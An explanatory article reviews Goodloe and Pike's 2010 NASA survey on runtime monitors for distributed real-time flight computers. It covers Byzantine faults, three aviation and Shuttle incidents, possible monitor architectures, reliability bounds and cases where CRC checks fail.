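# Goodloe and Pike's 2010 NASA survey on monitoring distributed real-time systems

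## Why did NASA want monitors for computers that were already redundant?

A runtime monitor is a program or device that observes a running system and checks its behaviour against a specification. In their NASA survey *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems*, Goodloe and Pike (2010) reviewed research on such monitors and asked whether they could make flight-critical computers more reliable. These computers form distributed systems, in which several machines, or nodes, share the work and exchange messages. They are also hard real-time systems, meaning that a missed deadline counts as a failure. An airliner or spacecraft already has several computers and several sets of sensors, so that the rest can carry on when one breaks. This redundancy works well against parts that break at random, one at a time, but much less well against designers' oversights, which are the main reason for adding monitors.

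Alwyn Goodloe worked at the National Institute of Aerospace, a non-profit in Virginia. Lee Pike worked at Galois, a company with expertise in formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify and verify software. NASA's Aviation Safety Program paid for the survey under contract NNL08AD13T. NASA's catalogue lists that contract as a task under a larger one, NNL08AA19B.

The survey was part of a longer project. In their slides *Monitor Synthesis*, Pike, Goodloe and Muñoz (2008) laid out a three-year plan with Pike as principal investigator. In the first year, the team would survey existing approaches and research how to monitor real-time constraints. In the second, it would develop a framework for generating monitors from specifications. In the third, it would build monitors for two data buses, NASA's SPIDER and TTTech's TTEthernet, and study how to make the monitors themselves fault-tolerant.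 The survey fits the plan for the first year, although NASA did not publish it until July 2010. The same contract produced Copilot, a language for writing runtime monitors.

### One failure in a billion hours

Goodloe and Pike use a target for flight-critical systems of at most a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of catastrophic failure per hour of operation. Citing a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, they explain that testing can't show that a system meets this target because it would take too many tests. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a laboratory running a thousand copies of a flight computer at once would need 114 years to accumulate them. Even if there were no failures, the evidence would be fairly weak, because a system with twice the permitted failure rate would have a 14% chance (e⁻²) of completing the billion hours without one.

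Mathematical proof avoids the waiting, but in 2010 Goodloe and Pike judged it impractical to prove the code of an industrial design ultra-reliable. Engineers usually prove properties of a model of the system, and someone must then show that the code matches the model. The closer the model is to the code, the more work the proof takes. DO-178B, the certification standard for airborne software at the time, relied on documented development processes and testing, neither of which guarantees that the software is correct.

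Besides testing, proof and certification, engineers can collect a fourth kind of evidence by monitoring the system while it is in service. The limits of those three methods are a reason to look further, but not yet a reason to expect monitors to do better, since nobody can test a monitor for a billion hours either.

### What a redundant system assumes

In fault tolerance, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the system can no longer do its job. If a sensor overheats and breaks, that is a fault. The wrong reading it then gives is an error, which may or may not lead to a failure.

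Goodloe and Pike classify a node by the messages that other nodes receive from it, following a scheme that Philip Thambidurai and You-Keun Park published in 1988:

- A good node has no fault.
- A benign node sends only messages that receivers can reliably recognise as bad, for instance because a checksum does not match or because the message arrives at the wrong time.
- A symmetric node sends every receiver the same message, but the content may be anything.
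- A Byzantine node, also called asymmetric, sends different messages to different receivers, and at least one of those messages is not detectably wrong.

Byzantine faults are particularly troublesome for redundant systems because those systems rely on comparing results. Suppose four computers read the same sensor, compute a command and vote on the result. The vote makes sense only if all four start from the same reading. If one gets a different but plausible reading, it will compute a different command, and the other three will outvote it even though it is working correctly.

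How many faults a system can survive therefore depends on their kind, which the survey illustrates with six nodes. If the designers treat every fault as Byzantine, six nodes can tolerate only one. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease had shown in 1982 that, with unsigned messages, a system needs at least 3m + 1 nodes to reach agreement despite m Byzantine faults, so tolerating one fault takes four nodes and tolerating two takes seven. But six nodes can tolerate one Byzantine fault and two benign ones together. The receivers recognise the messages from the two nodes with benign faults as bad and ignore them, which leaves four nodes, the minimum for tolerating the Byzantine fault.

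Designers of a redundant system state a maximum fault assumption, which specifies the kinds, number and arrival rate of faults under which the system is supposed to keep working. If faults exceed those limits, the system may do anything. For a commercial aircraft, statistical analysis should show that the chance of this happening is no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If it happens more often, a proof that the system works within the limits provides little assurance.

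Goodloe and Pike give several reasons to worry that a system's fault assumption might not hold. Designers have to choose it from incomplete data. Operators keep systems past their planned retirement and use them in ways nobody foresaw. The assumption also depends on the software having no systematic faults. Adding hardware to cover rarer faults makes component failures more frequent. If ten components each fail independently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour.

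*Toward Monitoring Fault-Tolerant Embedded Systems*, a short paper by Goodloe and Pike from the same project, lists three ways an ultra-reliable system can miss its target. More hardware faults may occur than expected, a hardware fault may have an unexpected effect on the whole system, or the software or design may contain a bug. The survey's case for monitoring rests on three incidents, and in none of them was the number of hardware faults the main problem.

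### The Space Shuttle *Discovery*, May 2008

The Space Shuttle flew with four general purpose computers working as a redundant set. Units called multiplexer-demultiplexers collected data from many of the sensors and sent it to the computers over shared buses. During preparations for mission STS-124, a diode failed in one of these units, Flight Aft 2.

Bergin (2008) reported the sequence in *STS-124* for the news site NASASpaceflight. Computer 4 received data from the unit that did not match the other computers' data, and they voted it out, as they were programmed to do. Three seconds later the same thing happened to computer 2. With those two powered down, a query to the faulty unit's built-in test register made computer 3 fall out of step with computer 1. Engineers ran computer 1 alone for a while to gather data, then stopped work and replaced the unit. All four computers were healthy. The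 fault was a bad diode in the unit, which had stayed in service while the computers fell out of agreement.

Goodloe and Pike interpret the failure as a breakdown of the assumption that computers on a shared bus always receive the same value. They describe the behaviour as consistent with a Byzantine fault, which seems right. NASA called it a "non-universal" input/output error, meaning one that does not affect all the computers alike.

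Goodloe and Pike also speculate that the designers left such faults out of the maximum fault assumption because they seemed too improbable to justify the extra complexity. The record fits this less well. Bergin (2008), in *STS-126*, quotes a NASA presentation from that November which identified the failed diode as the root cause and described the system's response as "nominal and per design". Flight rules already covered comparable failures in flight, crews and controllers had trained for them, and a separate backup flight system was available for ascent and entry. The Shuttle programme therefore knew about errors of this kind, which the main computers' voting logic could not handle, and relied on people and a backup system to deal with them.

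The survey also gets the circumstances wrong. The diode failed on the pad during the loading of hypergolic propellants (which ignite on contact with each other), at least two weeks before the launch on 31 May. The survey places the failure in the launch sequence and describes an aborted launch, while a 2011 paper by Pike and others puts it at the launch itself. According to Bergin, managers approved the replacement on the Wednesday before the agency's flight readiness review. NASASpaceflight's *Discovery’s STS-124 posed for smooth FRR, aided by Endeavour* (2008) dates the review to Monday 19 May, so the failure came no later than 14 May. The review then cleared the mission for 31 May, as Bergin reported in *FRR clears STS-124 for launch on May 31* (2008).

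### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, August 2005

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated both airliner incidents. The first involved a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event* (2007) traced the cause to a sensor that had broken four years earlier.

The 777 gets its air and motion data mainly from an air data inertial reference unit. The unit contains six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors, so an airline can safely put off a repair when one of them fails. Accelerometer 5 failed in June 2001. Most accelerometers output zero when they fail, but this one kept producing high values. The unit excluded it and logged a maintenance message, which did not require anyone to replace the unit.

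The aircraft's maintenance computer kept a record of the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started up. After a power cycle, the part of the software that chose sensors for flight control no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as faulty. As the aircraft climbed out of Perth, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded number 6 but let the faulty number 5 back into the calculation.

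About a second later the crew's displays showed the aircraft nearing its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose pitched up and the aircraft climbed from 38,000 to about 41,000 feet, while the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle added thrust based on the same bad data, so the pilot had to pull the levers back by hand. The crew returned to Perth with help from air traffic control, and nobody was hurt.

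This was a software error. The designers had assumed that an excluded sensor would stay excluded. Nothing in the ATSB's account suggests that different receivers got conflicting accelerations, so the fault was not Byzantine in any useful sense. Every version of the software had contained the error. Other code happened to suppress it in version 3, but version 4, released in December 1998, exposed it again. No certification test had covered the exact sequence of a sensor failing to a high value, a restart and a second sensor failure. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, but none of those units had given bad output.

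Goodloe and Pike describe the same mechanism as the final report, but they call the aircraft a 777-120 when it was a 777-200. They also write that the error went undetected in DO-178B certification, but the developers had worked to the earlier DO-178A and had already adopted some of the changes coming in DO-178B.

The ATSB's final report found that a check in the flight computer had prevented a more severe upset. The check compared the unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and selected the middle value. Boeing had kept it even though its own analysis during development concluded that the errors the check guarded against could not occur. This finding is more relevant to monitoring than anything the survey takes from the incident. It is also the closest the three incidents come to evidence that an independent comparison helps, although the check was part of the flight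 computer and not a separate monitor.

### Qantas Flight 72, October 2008

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from the crew. Goodloe and Pike relied on the preliminary findings of November 2008. The account of the incident changed considerably in the final report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), which appeared seventeen months after their survey.

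The A330 has three air data inertial reference units and three primary flight computers. The survey's diagram connects each unit to one computer, but in fact every computer read all three units. One of the values it took from them was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which must not grow too large or the aircraft stalls. For most values the computers used the median of the three. They could not safely do so here, because sensor 1 sat on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, the two on the right could agree on a wrong value. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with two safeguards:

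1. If either value strayed too far from the median of all three, the computer held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
2. If any value stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

When the 1.2-second holding period ended, the computer took one fresh average without comparing the sensors or limiting how fast the result could change. A spike shorter than one second would start the holding period without leading to a rejection. If a second spike was present exactly when the period ended, the computer used it in the calculation without either safeguard.

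Unit 1 began sending intermittent false values, marked as valid, two minutes before the first pitch-down. Airbus reproduced the pitch-down in simulations with a true angle of attack of 2.3° and a spike of 50.6°, which average to about 26°. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. They moved the elevators by 10°, of which 4° came from the stall protection and 6° from a correction for pitching up at high speed. The nose dropped to 8.4° below level, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before it climbed back. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

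In their shorter paper, Goodloe and Pike had called this an asymmetric fault, but the final report does not support asymmetry as the explanation. Each flight computer had two channels that checked each other and sampled the data at slightly different moments. Short spikes made the channels disagree for a while, which led to fault messages from computers 1 and 3 just after the first pitch-down. However, the algorithm would still have commanded the nose down if every channel had received exactly the same spikes. The designers had assumed that their filter would handle any bad data from a single unit, and they had not fully considered frequent spikes. A hardware problem exposed this design error. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, but could not establish what triggered this.

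Some of this was public before the survey came out. The ATSB stated in its first interim report, in March 2009, that the flight computers had failed to filter out some of the spikes, and it issued a second interim report that November.

The incident also complicates the argument from the one-in-a-billion target, because the certification rules applied that figure to catastrophic failures and the ATSB classed this one as hazardous. The rules allowed a hazardous failure up to once in ten million flight hours. The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with this single case, so the design was within the permitted range. A monitor meant to prevent another such event would therefore go beyond what the regulators required.

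### Monitoring research before 2010

Redundant computers do not protect against a mistake that every copy contains. Airbus had different teams write the software for the two channels of each flight computer, but both teams worked from the same specification, and both channels ran the same flawed calculation. A monitor that checks the system against a separately written specification might catch such a mistake. Goodloe and Pike looked for monitors that could do this in a distributed, hard real-time system and found very few.

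Most research concerned ordinary Java programs. Monitoring and Checking (MaC) targeted soft real-time applications, in which lateness degrades performance but does not count as a failure. The user writes requirements in one language and uses a second to define which program events are relevant to those requirements. The tools then insert probes to record the events and generate a checker for them. Monitor Oriented Programming (MOP) takes specifications written as annotations in the code and translates them into more Java code.

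A few projects came closer to avionics:

- RMOR, for programs in C, takes specifications in the form of state machines and adds monitoring code that needs only a fixed amount of memory, which suits small embedded computers.
- LOLA, for synchronous systems, in which all values advance step by step together, defines a monitor through equations between streams of values. The equation s = t₁ ∨ (t₂ ≤ 1), for example, makes the output s true at every step where the input t₁ is true or the input t₂ is at most 1.
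- BusMoP puts the monitor on a reprogrammable chip between a peripheral device and a computer's PCI bus, where it observes every data transfer and checks it against safety rules.

Goodloe and Pike knew of no work besides LOLA on specifying monitors for synchronous systems, even though avionics commonly follow that model. Most research on distributed systems did not address the hard cases. Andreas Bauer and colleagues had each node check its own behaviour and report violations to a central diagnosis program. Koushik Sen and colleagues let nodes check properties that involve other nodes, using the last known state of those nodes, which required extra messages. Separate theoretical work covered failure detectors, which keep a list at each node of the other nodes that seem to have crashed. One group reported a detector for Byzantine faults, but many other detectors could handle only benign faults.

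## Where can a monitor sit, and what must it not break?

Before proposing designs, Goodloe and Pike consider what a monitor of a distributed system could know. They start from a claim that they regard as uncontroversial and call the Distributed-System Monitoring Thesis: a monitor is simply one more process in the system that it watches. (They use "process" and "node" interchangeably.)

A monitor learns about other nodes the way they learn about each other, through messages and signals. These take time to arrive and may get lost or corrupted, so no monitor sees the state of the whole system at one instant. Engineers can give a monitor a more accurate clock or a direct channel from every node, but they could give any other node the same equipment, so Goodloe and Pike treat these privileges as differences of degree, not of kind. Every proven limit on distributed systems therefore applies to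 monitors too. For example, if it takes four computers to reach agreement despite one Byzantine fault, it also takes four monitors to agree among themselves under the same conditions.

Some of these limits apply even when nothing is broken. Suppose two nodes sample the same wire at the same time according to their own clocks. The clocks agree only to within some small interval, so one node samples slightly before the other. If the voltage crosses the detection threshold between the two samples, one node registers a signal and the other does not, and only one of them reports the sender as faulty. A monitor that checks deadlines has the same problem with events very close to the deadline, so it will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real fault.

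Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez describe similar difficulties in *Runtime Verification for Decentralised and Distributed Systems*. They cite work from the late 1980s that listed communication delays among the main obstacles, because delays make it hard to determine a system's state at any given time. They add that building a global view is sometimes impossible even in theory. The 1980s work also noted that monitoring a distributed system changes how it behaves, which is a particular concern in an aircraft.

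Monitors can still be useful under the thesis, but nobody can justify one by saying that it watches from outside and will therefore notice what the system's own nodes cannot. A better justification is that the monitor has an easier job. In *Monitoring Distributed Hard Real-Time Systems*, a project poster that predates the survey, Pike and Goodloe state that a monitor must be simpler than the software it monitors.

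### Four requirements

Goodloe and Pike say that a monitor benefits a system if it meets four requirements:

- Functionality: the monitor does not change what the system does unless the system violates its specification. This rules out a monitor that alters correct outputs, for instance.
- Schedulability: the monitor does not make the system miss deadlines, again unless the system has violated its specification. Monitoring code inserted into a program uses processor time, and monitors that send messages over the system's own channels use bandwidth. Either can make a correct program late.
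- Reliability: the system with the monitor is at least as reliable as the system alone.
- Certifiability: the monitor does not require undue changes to the system's source code or compiled code.

The first two constraints allow exceptions because a monitor may not only raise an alarm but also steer the system into a safe state, which can mean overriding its outputs and disrupting its schedule. Goodloe and Pike treat steering as a separate problem and do not develop it.

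### Certified software and runtime certification

Certifiability conflicts with the way most monitoring tools worked in 2010. MaC, MOP and RMOR all insert code into the program they monitor. A certificate rests on tests and reviews of a particular version of the software, and adding probes creates a different version. At best, the developer could combine an evaluation of the monitor with the existing evaluation of the system, but at worst would have to repeat all the verification with the monitor in place. Goodloe and Pike expect that changing the code will usually lead to something close to the worst case. In *Monitor Synthesis for Software Health Management*, Pike, Goodloe and colleagues (2011) shortened the rule to "Don't go changing sources" and dropped reliability from their list of constraints.

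The alternative is to run the monitor as a separate process and use the hardware to show that it cannot interfere. On a time-triggered bus, for example, nodes share a data link and each sends at times fixed in advance by a common schedule. If the hardware enforces the schedule, a monitor cannot delay another node's messages, whatever errors its software contains.

Certifiability also matters for runtime certification, an idea of John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. Certifiers normally judge a system on evidence gathered before it enters service. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed that monitors could supply some of the evidence during operation, as a supplement to the usual methods. The developer would first write an explicit argument that the system is safe, with its assumptions spelled out. Rushby gives such arguments the form

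A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that a design S provably meets a requirement R as long as the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Monitors could then check some of the assumptions while the system runs. Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software, so these are sensible things to check. But if the monitors required changes to the certified code, they would undermine the evidence that they were meant to supplement.

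Some assumptions are hard to check. Rushby's example is the Malaysia Airlines 777, whose software assumed on restarting that at most one accelerometer was faulty. Rushby considers it infeasible to monitor this assumption directly, because a system cannot always tell which of its components are faulty. That is true in general, but the 777 is a poor example of it. The maintenance computer had recorded the first failed accelerometer and the software correctly excluded the second, so a monitor with access to both facts could have detected that two were faulty.

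Rushby also argues that monitors should check properties of the whole system, because the DO-178B process already does well at making individual software units meet their requirements. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks. The one in charge was generating correct commands for the pumps, but a fault prevented it from putting them on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. A monitor would have missed the problem if it checked the computer's commands against its software requirements, but would have caught it by checking the amount of fuel in the tanks feeding the engines.

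If certifiers rely on evidence from monitors, they also need grounds for trusting the monitors. Goodloe and Pike note that runtime certification depends on monitors being free of faults, which is a demanding requirement. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) uses the weaker notion of "possibly perfect" software, which is small and simple enough that an assessor can assign a high probability that it will never fail.

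### When does a monitor make things worse?

The reliability requirement allows an unreliable monitor if it only records data for later analysis and cannot affect the system. The requirement also allows faults to spread from the monitor into the system, as long as the monitor prevents more failures than it causes.

Goodloe and Pike make this point with algebra and give no figures, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose a system fails at a rate λ, a monitor catches a fraction c of those failures in time to prevent harm, and the monitor causes new failures at a rate m. The combined failure rate is

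λ(1 − c) + m

and the monitor helps only if cλ is greater than m. Take a monitor that catches 99% of failures and adds 10⁻⁷ failures per hour of its own:

| System's true failure rate per hour | Failures the monitor does not prevent | Total with the monitor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | About nine times better |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 1% worse |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | About 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | About a hundred times worse |

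A monitor that helps a mediocre system can harm an excellent one, because the monitor itself doesn't fail less often when the system improves.

The system's original reliability therefore matters a great deal. Goodloe and Pike distinguish nominal reliability, which counts only random hardware failures caused by the environment, from actual reliability, which also includes the effects of design errors. A flight computer could have a nominal failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour but an actual rate of 10⁻⁶ because of a software mistake. Adding the monitor in the table would be a clear improvement on the actual rate, even though it would not be justified by the nominal rate. Goodloe and Pike therefore think a monitor may easily meet the reliability requirement when the system has unknown design errors, and they note that design errors lay behind all three of their incidents.

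Nobody knows the actual failure rate of airliner software. Rushby's slides, *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, offer two readings of its record. No aircraft had crashed because of software, which is consistent with a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. But there had been several incidents, so the rate might be only around 10⁻⁷. The illustrative monitor would seriously reduce reliability if the first reading is right, and would bring no benefit if the second is. A monitor for such software would have to cause failures much less often than once in ten million hours, which is too rare to establish by testing.

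The 99% figure also assumes that the system recovers safely after the monitor catches a failure. Rushby warns that local remedies such as retrying a calculation or rebooting add complexity and may not work. However, the monitor only has to choose a suitable response, not identify the exact fault. NASA's Faultfinder, an early diagnostic system for jet engines, had four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher.

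Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse the trade-off more rigorously. They consider a complex operational channel that does the work and a simple monitor that can raise an alarm. It would be wrong to multiply the failure rates of the two, since a situation that defeats one may also be difficult for the other. They use instead the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it contains some flaw that could ever make it fail. The monitor either has such a flaw or does not, whatever happens in flight. If the assessor already knows the two probabilities, learning that the monitor is flawed gives no information about whether the operational channel will fail in the next hour, so multiplying them is legitimate. This leads to two bounds:

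rate of missed failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P₁

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B × P₂

F_A is the failure rate of the operational channel, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause false alarms, and F_B is the rate of false alarms if it has such a flaw. M₁ and M₂ cover failures in anything the two channels share, such as sensors.

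The first bound is cautious because it assumes that a flawed monitor misses every failure. Even so, a P₁ of one in a thousand would remove most of the danger from missed failures if M₁ is small. False alarms are a new risk, and their bound does not include F_A, so a better operational channel does not reduce them. Littlewood and Rushby think that P₂ may need to be as low as one in a million unless false alarms do little harm. Extensive testing can relax this requirement somewhat by showing that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

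They then multiply each rate by the harm that kind of error causes. The four requirements do not include this harm, which can vary enormously. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The monitoring software classified such a rate as implausible, attributed it to a failed data bus and reset the bus, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while. The roll rate was real, but the monitor had worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have helped. On the A340, by contrast, a false fuel alarm would probably only have made the crew spend some time on a checklist. Yet the crew did not get a backup low-fuel warning, because the display system suppressed it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby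 suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms.

### Three places for a monitor

Goodloe and Pike propose three architectures, in order of increasing complexity, as concepts for future research. They do not build or measure any of them, so the advantages and drawbacks come from reasoning about the designs.

In the simplest design, the monitor sits on the system's existing data bus and receives messages like any other node. It checks messages for errors or verifies that they follow the expected pattern, and it sends messages only if it detects a catastrophic fault. BusMoP, the chip that monitors a PCI bus, works similarly. The monitor can check a node only through the node's messages on the bus, so the system's own nodes could detect anything the monitor detects if they included the same checks.

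In their shorter paper, Goodloe and Pike warn that a monitor on a shared bus could become a "babbling idiot", a node that sends continuously and takes up the bandwidth the others need. They call for a bus guardian, special hardware that prevents this. The survey describes a related failure, the "babbling monitor", which keeps reporting errors in a healthy system. A guardian that limits when the monitor may send does not solve this, since the monitor can send false reports at permitted times. Engineers could forbid the monitor to send on the bus, but it would then need another way to raise an alarm.

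The second architecture gives a single monitor its own bus. Each node sends the monitor copies of selected messages it has sent or received, and the monitor compares them. Monitoring traffic no longer competes with the system's own messages, and a fault on one bus need not affect the other. If engineers can show that a failed monitor simply goes silent, its failure does no harm beyond the loss of monitoring. A faulty node could still flood the monitor bus with messages and prevent the other nodes from reporting.

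This design is harder to reconcile with the certifiability requirement than the survey suggests. Goodloe and Pike call the changes to the system "ostensibly minor", but every node needs new code or hardware to copy its messages. In certified software, that means modifying every node's program, which the requirement is meant to avoid. The extra wiring may be easier to do without. TTEthernet, for example, can carry monitoring messages as ordinary Ethernet traffic and guarantees that they do not disturb safety-critical messages on the same network.

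In the third architecture, each node has its own monitor, and the monitors communicate over a separate network to agree on a diagnosis. A monitor can run on the same hardware as its node, which is cheaper, or on separate hardware, which makes it less likely that one fault will disable both. The monitor can also act as a guardian and stop its node from babbling. The survey also reviews the distributed monitors of Bauer and Sen, which were arranged similarly but shared the system's bus, so their traffic might have endangered hard deadlines.

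| | Monitor on the shared bus | Single monitor on its own bus | One monitor per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added hardware | Least, with no new bus | A monitor and a second bus connected to every node | A second network and up to one monitor computer per node |
| Interference with deadlines | None while it only listens, but anything it sends uses the system's bandwidth | Little on the data bus, though nodes spend time copying messages | Little on the data bus, but a monitor on its node's hardware may compete for processor time |
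| What it can see | Messages on the bus, as they reach the monitor | Copies of what each node sent or received | Each node's messages at that node, compared by exchange between monitors |
| If a monitor fails | It may flood the bus or raise false alarms | Monitoring stops, or false alarms may reach every node | The remaining monitors may be able to carry on |

Only the third design allows the monitors' network to be fault-tolerant when the system's own network is not, so engineers could "clamp on" fault tolerance to an existing system. This would be most useful for older aircraft and spacecraft whose computers are too expensive to redesign. By the monitoring thesis, though, the monitors form a second distributed system that must synchronise its own clocks and survive its own faults. The extra complexity could make the monitors less reliable, and Goodloe and Pike estimate that the added processors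 and connections might cost nearly as much as the original system. The added hardware may also exceed a vehicle's weight or power limits.

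## Can a monitor catch Byzantine faults and timing errors?

Part of the software in a fault-tolerant system does the system's work, such as computing commands for the elevators. The rest manages faults, for instance by voting out a computer that disagrees with the others. Fault-management software is especially hard to monitor because the right action depends on which hardware has failed. Voting out a computer is correct only if that computer is faulty. To judge the decision, a monitor would have to find out which hardware faults are present, which is the fault-management software's own job.

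Goodloe and Pike described this circularity in their 2009 paper. They advised against rebuilding the fault-management software inside the monitor, since the copy would be prone to the same errors as the original. They recommended that monitors instead look for faults outside the maximum fault assumption, which the system's own software was never designed to handle. Such a monitor only has to detect that a fault has occurred, not identify the faulty component.

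Goodloe and Pike's example is the Space Shuttle, where a bad diode gave healthy computers different data. A separate monitor could poll the four computers and raise an alarm if too few agreed. The paper's wording of this rule is garbled, but it seems to mean fewer than three. On *Discovery*, that alarm would have come when the second computer dropped out. The computers' own voting had already detected both disagreements, but it could not show the cause. A more useful monitor would have compared the data each computer received, which would have pointed to the faulty unit or its connections.

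The survey's discussion of a steam boiler suggests another way around the circularity, which is to check the physical result. The control software switches four pumps on and off, using a water-level sensor and a steam-rate sensor that may both fail. A monitor can ignore how the software handles those failures and check only that the water level q and the steam rate v stay within safe limits:

M_l ≤ q ≤ M_u and v ≤ W

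However, the monitor gets q and v from the same sensors, over a data bus. If the bus can deliver different values to different receivers, the monitor may get a safe reading while the controller gets a dangerous one.

### Comparing what the receivers got

The property to check is therefore consensus, meaning that all receivers of a broadcast obtain the same value. Goodloe and Pike consider whether each of their three architectures could check it in a system not designed to tolerate Byzantine faults.

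A monitor on the shared bus cannot reliably catch Byzantine faults or timing errors, because it is only another receiver. If a faulty sensor unit sends 5 to one computer and 7 to another, the monitor also receives a value, but it cannot determine from that value what the computers received.

A single monitor on its own bus can do better because it can compare the receivers' copies after checking that they belong to the same round of communication. This depends on the monitor and its links working correctly. If a link corrupts one copy, the monitor raises a false alarm even though the receivers agree. The monitor is less likely to miss a fault, because it would have to receive a wrong value as the right one or accept values that differ. Goodloe and Pike consider it reasonable to assume that the boiler's monitor is fault-free because it is so simple. Simplicity is a good reason to expect few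 design errors, but it does not prevent a broken wire or a failed chip.

With one monitor per node, no single monitor is essential, but each has only its own node's value. The monitors therefore have to exchange values, and a faulty monitor may send different values to different monitors. Goodloe and Pike conclude that if monitors can have Byzantine faults, they must run a Byzantine agreement algorithm, just as the original nodes would have had to.

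One could object that monitoring for these faults merely moves the complexity from the system to its monitors. Goodloe and Pike accept that such monitoring may be redundant and that designers should preferably make the system itself fault-tolerant. They reply that this is no longer an option for a legacy system, while monitors might still add the missing protection from outside. That is a fair defence of detection, but a Byzantine agreement algorithm inside the system also gives all healthy nodes a common value to work with. A monitor that finds a disagreement can raise an alarm, but a person or another mechanism still has to decide which value to use.

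### When both checksums pass

If receivers could always recognise a corrupted message, they could discard it and the fault would be benign. Many embedded systems use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) to detect corruption. The sender treats the bits of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and divides that polynomial by a fixed one, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. It appends the remainder to the message as a checksum. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result does not match the checksum.

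One such code, USB-5, protects short messages on USB connections. It appends five zeros to the message and divides the result by x⁵ + x² + 1 to produce a five-bit checksum. With an 11-bit message, it detects any error that changes one or two of the 16 transmitted bits.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes a fault that can defeat such a check. A damaged transmitter sometimes drives the wire to a level halfway between 0 and 1. Each receiver reads this level as either 0 or 1, and two receivers may read it differently. If the ambiguous bits fall in the right places, the receivers get different messages and both checksums pass. The paper calls this a "Schrödinger's CRC", after the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead.

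Pike (2009), in *Reconsidering cyclic redundancy checks*, gives an example with three half-strength bits:

| | Message | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver A | 10110110011 | 01001 |
| Signal on the wire | 1½11011½011 | ½1001 |
| Receiver B | 11110111011 | 11001 |

Receiver A reads every half-strength bit as 0, and receiver B reads every one as 1. Counting from x⁰ at the right-hand end of the checksum, the two words differ in the bits for x¹⁴, x⁸ and x⁴. In this arithmetic,

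x¹⁴ + x⁸ + x⁴ = x⁴(x⁵ + x² + 1)²

so the difference is an exact multiple of the divisor. If one word passes the check, the other must pass too, and here both do.

The survey gives a different example, which does not work. Its two received words differ by x⁵ + x³ + x, which is not a multiple of the divisor, so they cannot both pass the check. The correct checksums for its messages, 11111101101 and 11111101100, are 11010 and 11111.

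Most combinations of ambiguous bits are harmless. There are 560 ways to place three of them in a 16-bit word, and only 19 allow two different readings that both pass the CRC. Even those 19 cause harm only if the receivers read the bits in the right pattern. But a transmitter with a weak output may send many words. Pike quotes Paulitsch and colleagues, who consider the probability hard to evaluate and suggest using the device's failure rate as a worst-case estimate. For a device that fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, that estimate is ten thousand times the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. In a later short paper, Pike argued that the usual estimates of how many faults a CRC detects may be too optimistic where half-strength signals are the main problem.

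A single monitor on its own bus would catch the disagreement in Pike's example, even if the receivers sent it only their checksums, since 01001 and 11001 differ. Goodloe and Pike like this option because checksums take less bandwidth than full messages and, being shorter, are less likely to be corrupted on the way. But different messages can have the same checksum, and the monitor would then miss the disagreement. With USB-5, about 3% of all pairs of different 11-bit messages share a checksum. Goodloe and Pike call such a missed fault a "false negative", although a few pages earlier they use the same term for a false alarm.

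### Buses that run on a schedule

Timing errors can also cause Byzantine faults. The nodes of a time-triggered bus can keep to their common schedule only if their clocks stay synchronised. Pike's *Diagnosing a Failed Proof in Fault-Tolerance* lists four buses for controlling aircraft or cars: TTTech's Time-Triggered Architecture (TTA), Honeywell's SAFEbus, NASA Langley's SPIDER, and FlexRay, from a car industry consortium. FlexRay is time-triggered only in some configurations.

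If a node's clock runs too fast, the other nodes receive its messages earlier than expected and treat it as faulty. If a message arrives at the edge of the expected interval, some receivers may accept it while others reject it. The bus also provides the time reference and fault management for the functions that use it, so an error in its timing can affect all of them.

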